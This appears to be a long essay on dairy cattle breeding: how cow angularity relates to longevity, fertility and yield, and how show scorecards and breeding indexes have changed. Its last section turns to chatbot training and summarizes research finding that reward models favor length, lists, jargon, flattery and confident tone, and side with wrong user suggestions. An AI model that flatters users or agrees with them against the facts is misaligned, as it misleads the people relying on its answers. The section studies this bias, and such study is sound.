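| Sharp cows that leave within a year | 24% | 44% | 29% |
| Number of round cows | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Round cows that leave within a year | 20% | 40% | 35% |

Among both high-yielding and low-yielding cows, a sharp cow is more likely to leave the herd than a round one. Overall, though, sharp cows are less likely to leave, because most of them give a lot of milk and farmers tend to keep high-yielding cows.

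Farmers see a cow's actual herd life. Breeders with milk records can select for yield directly, so they need to know how long sharp cows last compared with round cows that give as much milk. In *Selection for longevity in dairy cattle*, Vollema (1998) advised breeders of dairy cattle generally to select on functional longevity, which is herd life adjusted for milk yield, although its heritability is below 0.10.

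Adjusting for milk yield can hide part of the harm that selection for milk does to cows. If high yield makes a cow thin, and thinness makes her ill, comparing cows with equal yields leaves out that effect. The adjustment also accounts for only one of the farmer's reasons for culling, low yield.

Researchers don't always use the terms the same way. Hu and colleagues list several published definitions of functional longevity, and one is the number of days between first calving and culling, which is actual herd life. A reader therefore has to check whether a study's statistical model included milk yield.

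The way researchers count days can also make a cow's productive life look longer because she conceived late. Farmers usually stop milking a cow about 60 days before she calves, which is about 220 days after she conceives. A cow that conceives on day 100 of her lactation therefore milks for about 320 days, and one that conceives on day 250 for about 470. Both cows get the same credit if researchers count at most 305 days per lactation, but if they count up to 500, the cow that conceived later appears to have had 150 more productive days.

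This choice of measure made little difference for American bulls in the 1990s. The official measure, productive life, counted at most ten months per lactation. Short and Lawlor (1992) counted the whole time from first calving to culling, up to 84 months of age. The genetic correlation between the two measures was 0.984.

### When farmers cull on looks

In American data from the 1990s, bulls with sharper daughters tended to have daughters that stayed in the herd longer. Genetic correlations of productive life with milk, fat, dairy form and udder traits ranged from 0.22 to 0.46.

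Productive life was not adjusted for yield, but the formula used above for days open gives a rough idea of what an adjustment would do. The genetic correlation between dairy form and milk is 0.49. If dairy form had the lowest correlation with productive life in that range and milk the highest, the correlation for dairy form at equal yield would be

(0.22 − 0.49 × 0.46) / √((1 − 0.49²)(1 − 0.46²)) ≈ −0.01

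or practically zero. If the two were the other way round, it would be about 0.41. On these figures, sharp cows lasted at least as long as round cows with the same yield.

Sharp cows may stay in a herd as long as round ones and still be less healthy, because owners who sell breeding stock may be slower to cull handsome cows than plain ones. Suppose that 25 of 100 sharp cows and 20 of 100 round ones leave a registered herd each year because of illness or infertility. If the owner also sells 10 of the round cows because he dislikes their looks, 30 round cows leave and only 25 sharp ones, so the sharp cows appear hardier even though more of them left because of illness or infertility.

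Adjusting for milk yield doesn't correct this bias, since the owner isn't culling on milk. Comparing half-sisters doesn't correct it either if owners in many herds share the same taste and keep a bull's sharp daughters longer than his plain ones. British geneticists concluded in 1991 that farmers with pedigree herds did cull on total type score in its own right.

In *Selection on Yield and Fitness Traits When Culling Holsteins*, Norman, Hutchison and colleagues (2007) compared the yield, final score and 14 type traits of American cows that farmers kept for another lactation with those of cows they culled. They used the differences to show how much farmers emphasized each trait, but a longevity researcher could take the same differences as evidence of which traits help a cow last.

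Researchers can reduce the problem by using the father's genetic evaluation for a trait instead of the cow's own score. They can then include cows that no classifier has scored, whose owners have less reason to care about type. *Relationships between sire genetic evaluations for conformation and functional herd life* used this method for 63,602 Holsteins in Quebec and adjusted for how much each cow's milk and fat yields differed from the average. Individual conformation traits had only low to moderate genetic relationships with functional herd life.

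### Angularity in Serbia

*Genetic Parameters for Functional Longevity, Type Traits, and Production* (Djedović, Vukasinovic and colleagues, 2023) analyzed records of 32,512 Serbian Holsteins that first calved between 1983 and 2015. Evaluators scored 24,103 of them for type in their first lactation, on a scale of 1 to 9. The study lists 9, the sharpest score, as the ideal for angularity, and the cows averaged 6.5. The longevity model adjusted for each cow's first-lactation yield relative to her herd, so the results are close to functional longevity.

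Angularity had a genetic correlation of −0.16 with length of productive life and −0.17 with the number of lactations. The standard errors for the longevity correlations were at most 0.05, so these are probably real, but they are small. From the published variances, the genetic standard deviation of productive life is √25,650, or about 160 days. One genetic standard deviation more angularity, about 0.6 points on the scale, would then go with

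0.16 × 160 = 26 days

less in the herd, out of an average of 1,292. The daughters of a bull that much sharper than average would lose about 13 days. Over their shorter lives, sharp cows gave slightly more milk, if anything, with a genetic correlation of 0.07 between angularity and lifetime yield. A Serbian farmer would have had little financial reason to complain about them.

Sharpness itself may not have shortened these cows' productive lives. Sharp cows in Serbia also tended to be tall (a genetic correlation of 0.69), and height had a stronger negative correlation with productive life (−0.27) than sharpness did. With height held constant, the correlation between sharpness and productive life is 0.04.

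Sharp cows also tended to have high rear udders (a correlation of 0.71), which breeders want. The correlation between sharpness and productive life is −0.29 when rear udder height is held constant, and about −0.11 when stature is held constant too, so any effect of sharpness on its own was small.

Wide-chested cows tended to be less angular, yet they left the herd as early as tall ones, with a correlation of −0.27, so lack of fat is not an obvious explanation either.

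Other estimates that Djedović and colleagues cite differ even in whether the correlation is positive or negative. Strapák and colleagues (2005) found a weak positive correlation of 0.14 between angularity and functional longevity. Wasana and colleagues found negative correlations between productive life and all the frame traits they studied, including dairy character.

### Stayability in Ningxia

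Stayability measures only whether a cow is still in the herd at a given time, so researchers can use it before they know when every cow will leave. In *Genetic Analysis of Stayability and its Relationships with Production, Conformation, Fertility*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied 56,630 Holsteins on 14 farms in Ningxia, in northwestern China. Farmers there replaced cows quickly, and only 23% were still in the herd three years after first calving.

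These are some of the approximate genetic correlations with staying in the herd:

| Months after first calving | 36 | 48 | 60 | 72 | 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angularity | −0.61 | −0.29 | −0.21 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| Stature | −0.50 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Fore udder attachment | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The model did not adjust for milk yield, so the correlations are with actual herd life. Cows with high genetic merit for milk stayed in the herd longer, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.65. If sharp cows in Ningxia gave more milk, as they do elsewhere, they left early despite their higher yield, and adjusting for yield would make the correlations for angularity more negative.

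The correlation weakens with time. Perhaps the sharp cows that couldn't cope left the herd within three years, and the rest were about as durable as their herdmates. Among cows with various diseases, those with a displaced abomasum had the shortest median survival, 1,350 days, which would fit early losses from metabolic disease. Infertile cows had the longest, 1,670 days, so slow conception may shorten a cow's life less than one would expect.

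But the figures for angularity rest on very few animals. The researchers correlated separate estimates of genetic merit, much as Rogers and colleagues did for disease. With this method, the standard error depends on the number of animals, roughly as

SE = √((1 − r²) / (n − 2))

The correlation for angularity at 36 months is −0.607, with a standard error of 0.076, which implies a sample size of about 110. The same calculation for stature gives a sample size of several thousand. At 72 and 84 months, the correlations for angularity are less than two standard errors from zero.

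Some of the Ningxia study's other results are also hard to believe. Rump width had a correlation of −0.91 with staying 42 months, but in the 2021 review, which has the same lead author, it is one of the two traits with the strongest favorable correlation with productive life. The Ningxia study supports the idea that sharp cows leave early, but it is weak evidence on its own.

### Whether moderately sharp cows last longest

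As with body fat and fertility, a genetic correlation can mislead if cows at both extremes do badly. Suppose cows with an angularity of 6 out of 9 stay in the herd longest. In a population that averages 4, sharper cows would stay longer, so the correlation would be positive. If breeders then raised the average to 8, the correlation would become negative, even though the biology had not changed.

An optimum of this kind could explain both the positive American figures and the later negative ones. A change in how farmers cull, or the different definitions of the trait, could also explain them. Researchers would have to compare survival at each score to tell these explanations apart. The Quebec study did test for both linear and nonlinear relationships.

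The evidence doesn't favor a moderate body size. Djedović and colleagues cite Špehar and colleagues, who found that less robust cows stayed in the herd longer than cows of moderate size, and Zavadilová and colleagues, who found that smaller and narrower cows had a lower risk of being culled. Hu and colleagues suggest that a moderate teat length is best, but their negative correlations show only that cows with shorter teats tended to stay longer.

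### The million-cow study

Breeders who pay for classification have long believed that type scores identify cows that can stand the strain of high yield. *A Million Reasons Why Conformation Matters*, a flyer Holstein Association USA printed in October 2022, reported that among one million Holsteins, the top quarter for type earned $2,678 more over their lives than the bottom quarter. The Bullvine uses these figures to support the breeders' view in a guide to the 2026 shows, but attributes them to "a 2025 study".

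The association's staff matched classification scores with milk and culling records. *Correlations Between Classification Scores and Economic Traits of Interest* (2022), one of the reports, lists 937,603 cows in 5,496 herds after data editing. The staff divided the cows into quarters by the first final score each received in her first lactation. The top quarter had scored 82 to 89, according to Mid-West Farm Report's *Good Cows Really Do Last Longer* (2022), and the bottom quarter had scored 76 or less, according to Hoard's Dairyman's *Conformation traits more than meets the eye*.

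Cows in the top quarter spent 142 more days in milk over their lives and gave 13,389 pounds more milk, adjusted for its energy content. At $20 per hundred pounds, the extra milk is worth $2,678 in gross revenue, before the farmer pays for the extra feed.

Some of the extra milk came from higher daily yield. In the first lactation, the top quarter gave 1,537 pounds more in 305 days, or about 5 pounds a day. If a low-scoring cow milks for 900 days in her life, an extra 5 pounds a day adds up to 4,500 pounds, a third of the lifetime difference. Most of the rest would come from milking for more days.

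The comparison is very large and adjusts for herd, year and season of calving, so good farms that also have better-looking cows can't explain the result. The association also required at least five herdmates for each cow, to limit the effect of owners who pamper a favorite cow.

But the study did not adjust for milk yield. High-scoring cows gave more milk from the start, which gave farmers a reason to keep them. Owners also knew the scores and could have used them to decide which cows to keep or sell. And a young cow that was already lame or had a damaged udder when the classifier came would have scored badly and left early, even if her inherited build caused neither. The study shows that high-scoring cows had longer actual herd lives, but not that their build was the reason.

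It is weaker still as a defense of sharpness, because udders, feet and legs make up 60% of the final score, while dairy form is only part of the 20% for dairy strength. Hoard's Dairyman reports that udder traits and feet and leg traits correlated most with milk yield and longevity. Bewley, who co-wrote the study, told Mid-West Farm Report that these were likely the most important traits for longevity.

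Results elsewhere are similar for udders, though less clearly so for feet. In Serbia, udder depth (scored higher for shallower udders) had a genetic correlation of 0.38 with productive life, the strongest of the 18 type traits. Raising the udder depth score by one genetic standard deviation would add about 61 days, more than twice the loss from the same increase in angularity. Foot angle's correlation was −0.12. In Ningxia, a firmly attached fore udder had the most consistently strong favorable correlation of any type trait. Schneider and colleagues, cited by Djedović and colleagues, found that udder traits and the overall type score had the greatest influence on culling in Quebec.

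A scorecard could therefore reward sharpness, which does a little harm, and still favor cows that last, because it gives so many points for udders. Based on the Serbian correlations, a family of cows one genetic standard deviation better than average for udder depth and one standard deviation sharper would still stay in the herd more than a month longer than average.

The correlations in the million-cow study can't show how much dairy form itself contributes to longevity, because the association correlated each trait with longevity separately. If sharp American cows also have high rear udders, as Serbian ones do, part of the correlation between dairy form and longevity would come from good udders. A fairer test would compare sharp and round cows with the same yield, udder and feet, preferably in herds whose owners don't sell breeding stock.

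eXtension's *Genetic Improvement of Dairy Cow Longevity* attributes a modest share of the differences in survival to conformation, and advises breeders to concentrate on direct measures of longevity, fertility and health. According to Hu and colleagues, an indirect trait is worth using when the square of its genetic correlation with longevity exceeds the heritability of longevity. In Serbia, that heritability was between 0.06 and 0.10, so udder depth meets the rule (0.38² = 0.14) but angularity does not (0.16² = 0.03).

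## What breed associations changed in their scorecards and breeding indexes

In their 2004 paper on days open, Dechow and colleagues wrote that classifiers could keep giving a cow some credit for dairy form, or sharpness, in her final score, because sharp cows tend to give more milk. But they recommended that breeders should put a negative weight on dairy form when choosing bulls. Three of the five authors worked for organizations that could act on this advice. Klei and Lawlor were at Holstein Association USA, and VanRaden was at the US Department of Agriculture laboratory that develops Net Merit, the index of lifetime profit.

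### Sharpness once milk is on record

The argument begins with the claim that a breeder who has milk records no longer needs sharpness as a sign of milk. The paper's own figures support this. Its 19 newly tested bulls had an average reliability of 0.86 for milk and 0.81 for dairy form. If a is the reliability of a direct evaluation and b the reliability of a prediction from another trait, the two together have a reliability of about

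(a + b − 2ab) / (1 − ab)

By 2004, dairy form was more useful as a warning about fertility than as a sign of milk. Adding it to evaluations of days open, a measure of fertility, raised their average reliability from 0.44 to 0.50. Dairy form predicts milk with a reliability of 0.49² × 0.81 = 0.19, so adding it to milk evaluations would raise their reliability from 0.86 to less than 0.87.

Sharpness does harm even at the same milk yield, since its genetic correlation with days open was still 0.38 after adjustment for yield, but the cost is small. VanRaden, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit*, charge $0.95 for each extra day open in each of 2.39 lactations. With the European standard deviations used earlier, a bull one standard deviation sharper than another with the same milk figure would have daughters that took 1.3 to 1.7 days longer to conceive. That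 would cost $3 to $4 per daughter over her lifetime, while the standard deviation of Net Merit is $234. If delayed pregnancy were the only harm, the penalty for sharpness should be slight.

Breeders had already been through a similar argument about big cows, which they favored for many years. Many studies concluded that an index should count size against a cow, because it already gave her credit for her milk but ignored the extra feed she ate. VanRaden and colleagues work out the price as follows. One unit of the body weight composite, a figure calculated from type scores, stands for 35 pounds of cow, and each pound of cow needs 4.5 pounds of feed per lactation, which makes 158 pounds. Other costs and income, such as the beef value of a heavier cow, bring this down to 138 pounds. The lifetime cost is then

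138 × 2.8 lactations × $0.12 = $46

A big cow costs more to feed even if she is healthy and fertile, whereas a sharp cow costs more only if she conceives late or falls ill. There is much less reason to penalize sharpness as a sign of infertility in an index that already penalizes late conception and illness. The same reasoning removed the credit for sharpness as a sign of milk.

How far it weakens the penalty depends on how well breeders know a bull's fertility. Suppose a breeder predicts a bull's true merit for days open from his evaluations for days open and dairy form, all in standard deviations. Leaving milk out for simplicity, the best weight for dairy form is

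r_g (1 − R_F) / (1 − r_g² R_F R_D)

where r_g is the genetic correlation between the traits, and R_F and R_D are the reliabilities of the evaluations for fertility and dairy form. With no fertility records, the weight is 0.48. At the 0.44 reliability of Dechow's 19 bulls it is 0.29. VanRaden and colleagues use an example bull with a reliability of 0.79 for daughter pregnancy rate, the American evaluation of cow fertility, and for him the weight would be 0.12. It reaches zero when breeders know fertility exactly.

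Estimates are still inexact, even for the most admired bulls. Graham and Comstock (2026), in *Geneticist Insights*, describe the bull that led the association's ranking of daughter-tested bulls in December 2025. By April, the number of his daughters with production records had risen from about 450 to over 2,300, and his fertility figure fell as their breeding records came in.

The weakest part of Dechow's advice is the exception for the final score. The association uses a cow's final score to calculate her father's PTA for type, and breeders select on that PTA. If classifiers give credit for sharpness in the final score, breeders can therefore still end up selecting for it. Dechow and his coauthors expected most commercial producers to accept selection for lower dairy form, since fertility matters more to their income than type does.

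### The show scorecards of 2009 and 2025

The Purebred Dairy Cattle Association revised its show scorecard in 2009 and merged dairy character and body capacity into a single division, dairy strength. The change was meant to balance sharpness with substance, and the weights moved as follows:

| 1994 card | Points | 2009 and 2025 cards | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy character | 20 | Dairy strength | 25 |
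| Body capacity | 10 | | |
| Frame | 15 | Frame | 15 |
| Feet and legs | 15 | Feet and legs | 20 |
| Udder | 40 | Udder | 40 |

The five points that feet and legs gained came from sharpness. Within dairy strength on the current Purebred Dairy Cattle Association scorecard, the chest and barrel together are worth 10 points, the same as body capacity in 1994. The parts that the old card listed under dairy character are now worth 15 points instead of 20: 8 for the ribs, 2 each for the thighs, neck and withers, and 1 for the skin. The actual loss is probably a little larger, because the rib description now also covers a full, well-sprung rib, which relates to capacity.

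The 2025 revision barely changed this division. "General openness and angularity" still come first among the major considerations, though the cow must also keep her strength and width of chest. Judges still look for lean thighs, a long, lean neck and sharp withers. The clearest change to the points was in the udder. The fore and rear udder now count 7 points each in every breed, as they did only for Holsteins under the 2009 card.

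Like the 2009 card, the 2025 card specifies that body condition should suit the stage of lactation but lists only overconditioning, not thinness, as a defect. A mature Holstein should weigh at least 1,600 pounds, which gives some protection against frailty, though a tall cow can reach that weight with little fat. Only the Brown Swiss breed description calls frailness undesirable.

Only the 6 points for thighs, neck and withers reward leanness fairly directly. The remaining incentive to show a thin cow probably comes less from the points than from judges' habit of praising one cow as sharper than another, which the revised card still allows.

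### Classification in the United States and Britain

Holstein Association USA made a similar change to its on-farm scoring. In 1967, dairy character and body capacity each made up 20% of a Holstein's score. Today dairy strength makes up 20%, and front end and capacity makes up 15%. Trade accounts don't always match the official divisions. The Bullvine's *The Ultimate Dairy Show Guide for 2026* lists "Frame" as one of the five divisions, while the association lists "front end and capacity" and "rump". The guide also describes the top of the angularity scale as "Open/sharp", a decade after the international federation removed openness from the definition.

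Holstein UK, by contrast, gave angularity its own division. According to Farmers Weekly's *What changes are Holstein UK making to type classification?*, the old system gave 15% each to body conformation and dairy strength, and angularity was one of six traits that shared that 30%. The society replaced the two divisions with dairy capacity, rump and dairy character, at 10% each. Angularity is the only trait in dairy character. If the six traits previously had equal weight, angularity's share doubled from 5% to 10%.

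This is surprising, because the society's head of breed development, Meurig James, had criticised an earlier preference for sharpness. He told Farmers Weekly that the revision of the late 1990s concentrated on stature and dairy character to get more milk. He said cows became too tall and too narrow and "burned out after only a few lactations", so breeders turned to medium-sized, robust animals. James had classified cows for 25 years, but this is his recollection, and he doesn't separate the effects of sharpness, height and yield. He said the new divisions were meant to correct faults such as high pin bones, short teats and overly straight legs.

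A breed society can give full marks to an intermediate score, and if Holstein UK does so for angularity, the new separate division could penalize extreme sharpness rather than reward it. But a wide chest can no longer offset a poor angularity score within the same division, as it presumably could before.

### Dairy form in the Total Performance Index

Holstein Association USA ranks bulls and cows by its Total Performance Index (TPI), which combines production, conformation, health and fertility. In the 2015 and 2017 formulas, which The Bullvine reprinted, dairy form has a weight of −1%. The association therefore penalized sharpness, as Dechow and colleagues had advised, but only slightly. It is unclear when the negative weight began. *Holstein Association USA Updates Total Performance Index*, a Dairy Herd Management article on the January 2010 revision, mentions udders, feet, body size and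 fertility but not dairy form.

Even with this penalty, the top-ranked bulls had daughters that were more angular than average. In *Total Performance Index® (TPI)*, Lawlor (2017) compared the top 100 daughter-tested bulls under the outgoing formula with the top 100 under its replacement. Dairy form averaged 0.95 standard deviations above the breed average in the first group and 0.97 in the second, which Lawlor reported as no change. On the 50-point scale, 0.95 is about 1.5 points more open than the breed average, and it would go with somewhat thinner daughters.

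One reason is that a weight of −1% can do very little against the other parts of the index. Each part moves dairy form roughly in proportion to its own weight multiplied by its genetic correlation with dairy form. For the main parts of the 2015 formula, the American correlations from around 2000 give these figures:

| Part of the index | Weight | Correlation with dairy form | Effect on dairy form |
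|---|---|---|---|
| Fat and protein | 43 | 0.49 | +21 |
| Type (final score) | 8 | 0.34 | +2.7 |
| Udder composite | 11 | 0.10 | +1.1 |
| Fertility index | 13 | −0.48 | −6.2 |
| Dairy form | −1 | 1.00 | −1 |

The first row uses milk volume's correlation with dairy form for fat and protein as well, which may be too high. Even if it is, the credit for type alone would more than cancel the direct penalty. The fertility index counts against sharpness about six times as much as the penalty does.

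The top 100 bulls were about as sharp as the others on the market, though by this calculation they should have been much sharper. The Bullvine gives an average of 1.00 for all available American Holstein bulls in April 2017, slightly above the top 100's 0.95. The links with yield must have been weaker by then, or other parts of the index offset them. A better explanation for the 0.95 is that nearly all the bulls on sale were sharp by the scale's standard, since its zero point is the average of cows born some years earlier.

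In 2017 the association corrected the index for height, more forcefully than it ever did for sharpness. Tall bulls had been getting high figures for udders and for feet and legs. According to The Bullvine, classifiers let one outstanding feature influence how they score the rest of the cow, so tall cows got too much credit for their udders and short cows too little. Part of the connection may be genetic, since tall cows tend to have high, wide rear udders. The association subtracted a share of each bull's stature from his udder composite and his feet and legs composite. Among the top 200 young bulls, the correlation with stature had been 0.36 for udders and 0.40 for feet and legs, and Lawlor reports that both fell close to zero.

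Holstein Association USA removed the penalty for dairy form from its TPI formula in April 2020. The Bullvine's *Holstein Association USA Adjusts TPI® Formula* (2020) reports that the association moved one percentage point of weight from dairy form to productive life. Dairy form is also absent from the formula in Cowsmo's *Holstein USA Provides Insight on April 2021 TPI Modifications* (2021) and in Holstein Association USA's *TPI Formula* (2025). The 2025 document still gives conformation 26% of the index, which is the old total that included dairy form. The remaining weights, as Alta Genetics (2026) lists them, are 11% for the udder, 8% for type and 6% for feet and legs, which add up to 25%.

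The same revision added evaluations for six diseases to the index, including ketosis and displaced abomasum. A year later, VanRaden and colleagues wrote that direct measures of income and expense can replace indicator traits once there are enough data. The timing of the revision fits that principle, but the association didn't say that the disease evaluations made the penalty for dairy form unnecessary.

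The replacement left a gap, because none of the six diseases affects the feet. The most consistent finding in the Danish records was that sharp cows had a higher risk of foot and leg disease, and body condition didn't explain it. The feet and legs composite can't be relied on to detect the problem either. VanRaden and colleagues reduced its weight in Net Merit because its linear traits have little correlation with hoof health or lameness. Productive life and livability, the share of cows that don't die on the farm, would reflect only cases severe enough to end a cow's time in the herd.

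### How direct fertility figures took over

The US Department of Agriculture's indexes covered only yield from 1971. VanRaden (2004), in *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit*, gives 1994 as the year that productive life and somatic cell score (a sign of udder infection) entered, followed by conformation in 2000 and by cow fertility and calving ease in 2003. Dairy form has no weight of its own in any Net Merit formula from 2000 to 2018. These are some of the weights, in percent, that Ag Proud (2018) reproduces:

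| | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2010 | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter pregnancy rate | – | 7 | 9 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Conception rates | – | – | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Productive life and livability | 14 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| Body size or weight | −4 | −3 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −5 |

The new formula at first changed the ranking of bulls only slightly, but small changes add up when breeders apply them to every generation. *Changes to Evaluation System* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) put the correlation between the old and new formulas at 0.98 for recently tested bulls.

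Holstein Association USA also gave more weight to productive life and daughter pregnancy rate in May 2007, according to Ag Proud's *Breeders circle* (2007). It did so again in 2010, when it raised the combined share of health and fertility from 27% to 33%. Lawlor explained at the time that genomic evaluations had made it easier to improve traits of low heritability. These evaluations predict a bull's merit from his DNA, so breeders can estimate his daughters' fertility before he has any. Dechow and colleagues had proposed using dairy form for the same purpose.

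The TPI's fertility index has also changed. In 2021, daughter pregnancy rate made up 70% of it and cow conception rate 10%. By 2025, each made up 40%. Daughter pregnancy rate reflects the whole time from calving to conception, while conception rate reflects only whether an insemination succeeds. Thin cows seem to be delayed mostly before the first insemination, so the newer mix probably selects a little less against thinness, even though fertility still makes up 13% of the TPI.

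Cowsmo's *New method of measuring Daughter Pregnancy rate introduced* reports that breeders' emphasis on fertility from 2000 onward halted its long genetic decline, and that the Holstein was the only breed with a significant upturn. Selection on daughter pregnancy rate can't have started the change, because the evaluation wasn't added to Net Merit until 2003. Selection for productive life may have helped before then, because a bull whose daughters often failed to conceive would also have had daughters that left the herd early.

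Net Merit mainly keeps fertility steady while milk yield rises quickly, and breeders can expect only a modest improvement in fertility. VanRaden and colleagues predicted that a decade of selection on the 2021 formula would raise daughter pregnancy rate by 0.58 percentage points and milk yield by 2,540 pounds. Each percentage point equals four fewer days open, so cows would conceive about 2.3 days sooner. In the North Carolina herds of the 1980s, selection for yield had added about 11 days open per decade.

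### Smaller cows and an unmeasured trend in fat

No comparable trend exists for body fat, because the United States has had no national evaluation of bulls for body condition. The averages for dairy form are also hard to follow over time, because the zero point resets whenever the reference group changes. CDCB, the council that publishes the national evaluations, moved the reference group from cows born in 2015 to cows born in 2020 (CDCB, 2025), so a bull at +1.0 in 2017 and a bull at +1.0 in 2026 don't have equally angular daughters.

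Some recent changes may favor thinner cows. Lawlor says the body weight composite reflects both a cow's size and how much extra condition she carries, so breeders who select against it may get cows with less fat as well as smaller frames. The 2021 version of Net Merit put 9.4% of its emphasis on selecting against this composite and was expected to make cows about 50 pounds lighter in a decade. Determining how much of that loss would be fat requires tracking body condition.

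Feed efficiency carries a similar risk. Residual feed intake is the difference between what a cow eats and what her yield and weight predict, and Net Merit rewards cows that eat less than predicted. VanRaden, Toghiani and colleagues changed its share of the emphasis from −3.8% in the 2021 formula to −6.8% in *Net merit as a measure of lifetime profit* (2025). A cow can eat less than predicted because she uses her feed better or because she is living off her own fat. The evaluators adjust for changes in her weight, but VanRaden and colleagues noted in 2021 that their feed model did not account for changes in body composition. Net Merit's weights on fertility and disease should penalize bulls whose daughters rely too heavily on their fat, but only after the harm appears in the records.

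### A composite with a limit on sharpness

In 2026, Holstein Association USA gave dairy form a positive weight again in a new index, the Holstein Conformation Composite. *About the Holstein Conformation Composite (HCC)*, by the association's geneticists Graham and Bewley, describes it as a tool for breeding moderate, balanced cows that last. The index combines 18 linear traits and subtracts a penalty for each that grows with the square of a bull's distance from that trait's optimum.

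For dairy form, the optimum is 1.0 above the breed average and the weight is 4. If the penalty is the weight times the squared distance from the optimum, an average bull loses 4 × 1² = 4 points, and a very sharp bull at +3.0 loses 4 × 2² = 16, as much as a round one at −1.0. Under a linear weight, a sharper bull would always score higher, but here sharpness beyond +1.0 lowers the score.

The composite probably won't make cows thinner, because it also favors strength, with a weight of 9 and an optimum of +1.5, and strong cows tend to be fatter. From the genetic correlations of Dechow's 1997 to 2000 data, one can predict body condition from the two traits together. The weights are 0.62 for strength and −0.63 for dairy form, so a bull at both optimums would have a merit for body condition of

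0.62 × 1.5 − 0.63 × 1.0 = +0.3

standard deviations. His daughters would be slightly fatter than average, despite being sharper. This ignores the other 16 traits, including stature, which has the largest weight, 15, and an optimum well below average.

*Finding Balanced Holstein Confirmation Selection* (2026), from Select Sires, a company that sells bull semen, reports why Bewley and Graham wanted optimum values for traits. They argued that breeders had long assumed more of a good trait was always better. The results they cited, which did not include sharpness, were legs that were too straight, teats that were too short and cows that were perhaps too tall.

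Graham and Bewley also published how the new composite and the older PTA for type correlate with other evaluations among 4,375 available bulls:

| Evaluation | PTA for type | New composite |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter pregnancy rate | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| Productive life | −0.42 | 0.22 |
| Livability | −0.55 | 0.10 |
| Net Merit | −0.43 | 0.13 |

Select Sires calls the relationship between type and productive life "slightly negative", but at −0.42 it is more than slight. These figures compare bulls' genetic merit, while the association's million-cow study, in which high-scoring cows stayed in the herd longer, compared cows, whose owners could see their looks and their milk. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict.

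The way companies choose bulls may also exaggerate the negative correlations. A company will sell a bull with excellent type or an excellent profit figure even if he is poor on the other, but it has little reason to keep one that is poor at both. Among the bulls on the market, those with good type will then tend to have weaker figures for everything else, even if type and those figures are unrelated in the breed as a whole.

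To the extent the relationship is real, it is more likely due to size than to sharpness. The PTA for type had a correlation of 0.65 with the body weight composite, so bulls with a high PTA for type mostly sired big, heavy daughters. The association still publishes the PTA for type, gives it 8% of the weight in the TPI and classifies cows as before. Breeders can choose whether to use the new composite alongside the PTA for type.

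## Human raters and surface features in the training of AI systems

Developers of AI chatbots also rely on people's judgments of quality when they have nothing better to measure. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. To make it a useful assistant, developers train it further and reward good answers. They can check some answers directly, for instance by comparing a sum with the correct result or testing a computer program. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, they use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer.

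### From paired choices to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The rater is often a person, but some widely used collections of these choices come from AI models, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of prose style in research papers.

Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is

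P(answer 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one scores a point higher, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so an answer gains as much from looking thorough as from being correct if both win equally often.

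In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also penalize the language model for drifting too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time. Long answers score ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points higher than short ones by the first formula. A language model that began by giving long and short answers equally often would end up giving long ones 69% of the time with β = 0.5, and 98% of the time with the weaker penalty of β = 0.1.

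### Length, lists, confidence and agreement

Researchers had documented several of these habits by 2024, and the study of prose style summarizes their work. Singhal and colleagues (2024) attributed much of the measured gain from preference training to longer answers. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters and reward models favor answers that match the user's views. AI judges have similar weaknesses. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reported that these judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety.

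Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features separately: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to tone that feature down. The two rewritten answers formed a pair that differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three commercial AI judges.

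The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness but agreed fairly well on lists, which people also liked.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the problem in the earlier human choices used to train the reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer used one. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. In the controlled test, however, people on average slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a mean correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model favored them (+0.36). The raters' taste therefore explains only part of the bias, and the reward model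 added the rest.

This experiment used human preference as its standard, and people can prefer a wrong answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used questions with known answers to test five reward models, including the one then at the top of a standard ranking. For each model they kept only the questions on which it gave the correct answer the highest score. They then added a suggestion from the user, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the reward model sided with the user:

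| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Even the best of the five gave up a correct answer about one time in four because the user had suggested a wrong one.

The models also rewarded a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave a higher score to the one without the hedge.

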